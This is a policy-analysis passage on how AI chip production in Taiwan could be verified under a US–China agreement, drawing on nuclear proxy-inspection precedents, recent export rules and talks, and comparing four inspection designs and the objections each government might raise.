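In verification by proxy, an international body inspects a territory that isn't a member, and a member state backs the territory's obligations. In the plutonium case, the United States was the proxy and China was the government most likely to object. Both opposed a Taiwanese bomb, and the United States had no use for Taiwan's plutonium.

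The United States has many uses for Taiwan's AI chips, and it also restricts what China can buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which would probably help run any inventory, describes part of its mission as "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that the United States would report a fab for understating its yield if the surplus dies went to American companies. They could also suspect that the inspectors' records would help BIS find more Chinese customers to cut off.

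The nuclear agreements contain some protection against a self-interested sponsor, but not enough. In 2013 AIT promised not to use its control over reprocessing and stored material to gain a commercial advantage. If Taiwan thinks AIT has broken that promise, the agreement provides only for negotiation. The 1971 agreement is stronger because any party can demand arbitration, but China is not a party to it. In a chip agreement, China would want the right to start a case itself.

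Beijing would also want to see the evidence, but Taipei would be unlikely to let Chinese officials into TSMC's fabs. If Taiwan could object to individual inspectors, as it can under the nuclear rules, it would probably reject Chinese ones. Inspectors from other countries could do the work instead and send identical reports to Washington and Beijing. South Korean memory makers could supply their own figures for deliveries to the packaging plants, which would give Beijing a check that did not come from the United States or Taiwan.

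Beijing might still have reason to accept a biased proxy. Nobody now limits how many chips American companies may buy from TSMC, so even a leaky limit would leave China better off. This argument is weaker if China has to limit its own fabs in return, because Chinese companies would then give up production in exchange for an American limit that Beijing could not confirm.

### Where the US–China talks stand

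The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but they have not disclosed any talks about counting chips. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to open what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry described it as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a channel for communicating about incidents.

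On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He was speaking before a meeting between Trump and Xi planned for the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November, and warned against "illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The new BIS rule, aimed mainly at Chinese companies, took effect on 19 November.

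Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to produce comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Inspecting fabs would require far more trust than an incident channel. Still, the technical staff Triolo wants for the channel would be the first people in both capitals whose job was to exchange facts about AI with the other side.

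### Four possible designs

The closest copy of the nuclear arrangement would be an AIT–TECRO agreement that assigned inspections to an international body. An inspectorate could also contract directly with the companies, count chips after they leave Taiwan, or inspect fabs in the United States and China.

| Design | Who must consent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| AIT–TECRO agreement with an international body | Taipei, Washington and the body's members, probably including Beijing | Fabs outside Taiwan, chips already sold, and buyers who pass chips on |
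| Contracts with the companies | TSMC, its suppliers and its customers; in practice Taipei and Washington too | Companies that refuse, and orders that a government tells a company to conceal |
| Counting at ports and data centres outside Taiwan | Countries that receive the chips, and data-centre owners | Chips that stay in Taiwan, small consignments, and surplus dies hidden at a fab |
| Reciprocal inspection of American and Chinese fabs | Washington, Beijing and the fabs' owners | Chips made in Taiwan |

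The objections attributed here to each government are inferences from how it has behaved over nuclear inspections, trade and export controls.

**An AIT–TECRO agreement** is the only one of the four in which a government would promise to open Taiwan's fabs. Taipei could object that it was accepting limits on its main industry from a body in which it had no vote. It might ask for membership as a customs territory, or for firmer American security promises. Beijing has tolerated AIT–TECRO nuclear agreements, but it did not have to approve them. It would be asked to endorse this one, and would probably insist at least that the body write "Taiwan, China", as the IAEA does. Washington would have to let an international body see how many chips American companies receive. If the agreement included a second list for the United States, as the 1971 agreement did, TSMC's plants in Arizona could be open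 to inspection too.

An inspectorate could ask TSMC to accept audits by contract, and TSMC's largest customers could make the audits a condition of their orders. American export rules already work partly this way, since BIS makes its checks easier to pass for chip designers and packaging companies it has approved. A contract with TSMC also wouldn't have to say which state Taiwan belongs to, so it would avoid the dispute that has surrounded the nuclear inspections since 1971.

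Taipei would probably dislike having outsiders audit its most important company without government supervision, and it could forbid TSMC to hand over sensitive information. Beijing might like the form of the arrangement but doubt that TSMC would reveal a secret American order. Washington could block the audits. Its export rules cover technology as well as goods, so showing a Chinese inspector how an American machine works might require a licence. The penalties would also be weak, because a company that broke the contract would face only a lawsuit or lost business. A government could also order the company to break it.

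Much of the paperwork for counting chips outside Taiwan already exists. Under the November rule, shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

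Those records were designed to enforce American sanctions, so they would leave large gaps in a general count. The November rule applies once a data centre provides Chinese companies with computing power equal to about 750 H100 chips, while the draft treaty would register any cluster of more than 16. An inspectorate that relied on the American threshold could miss clusters about 47 times the treaty's limit, as well as clusters of any size that served nobody from a restricted country.

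Checking chip shipments at ports would be difficult too. Taiwan has taken part in American cargo-screening programmes since 2004, including one that detects radioactive material, but chips give off no radiation. Customs officers elsewhere would have to trust the paperwork or open the boxes.

Taipei would have the least reason to object, because no inspector would enter Taiwan. Beijing would presumably regard the count as more sanctions enforcement unless it included American data centres. Including them would require Washington to open them to an inspectorate whose reports went to China. The receiving countries might also object, because they would be enforcing an agreement between larger powers.

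**Reciprocal inspection of American and Chinese fabs.** Reciprocal inspection would appeal to Beijing mainly because American chip production would be open to the same checks as China's. The United States has accepted inspections voluntarily before. It has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA for its civilian nuclear facilities since 1980, although the NPT does not require one from a country with nuclear weapons, and it added an Additional Protocol in 2009.

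Beijing might still refuse, because inspectors would learn how advanced its fabs were and which restricted machines they had bought. Washington would worry about Chinese inspectors learning from the most advanced plants in America. Taipei would be spared inspections, but it would have no say while its protector and its main adversary made rules for the industry it leads. The design would also leave out most of the world's advanced logic dies for now, though it would cover more as TSMC's American plants grew.

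Counting chips in data centres could begin soonest, because it needs the least from Taiwan and many of the records already exist. But it could not reveal dies that a fab had hidden, so any strict limit on production would eventually need inspectors inside the fabs in Taiwan. Beijing might accept an American proxy in Taiwan more readily if inspectors it trusted were already working at TSMC's plants in the United States. If the same process ran in Arizona and Taiwan, those inspectors could compare the yields TSMC declared in each place and ask about any difference that the age of the plants did not explain.
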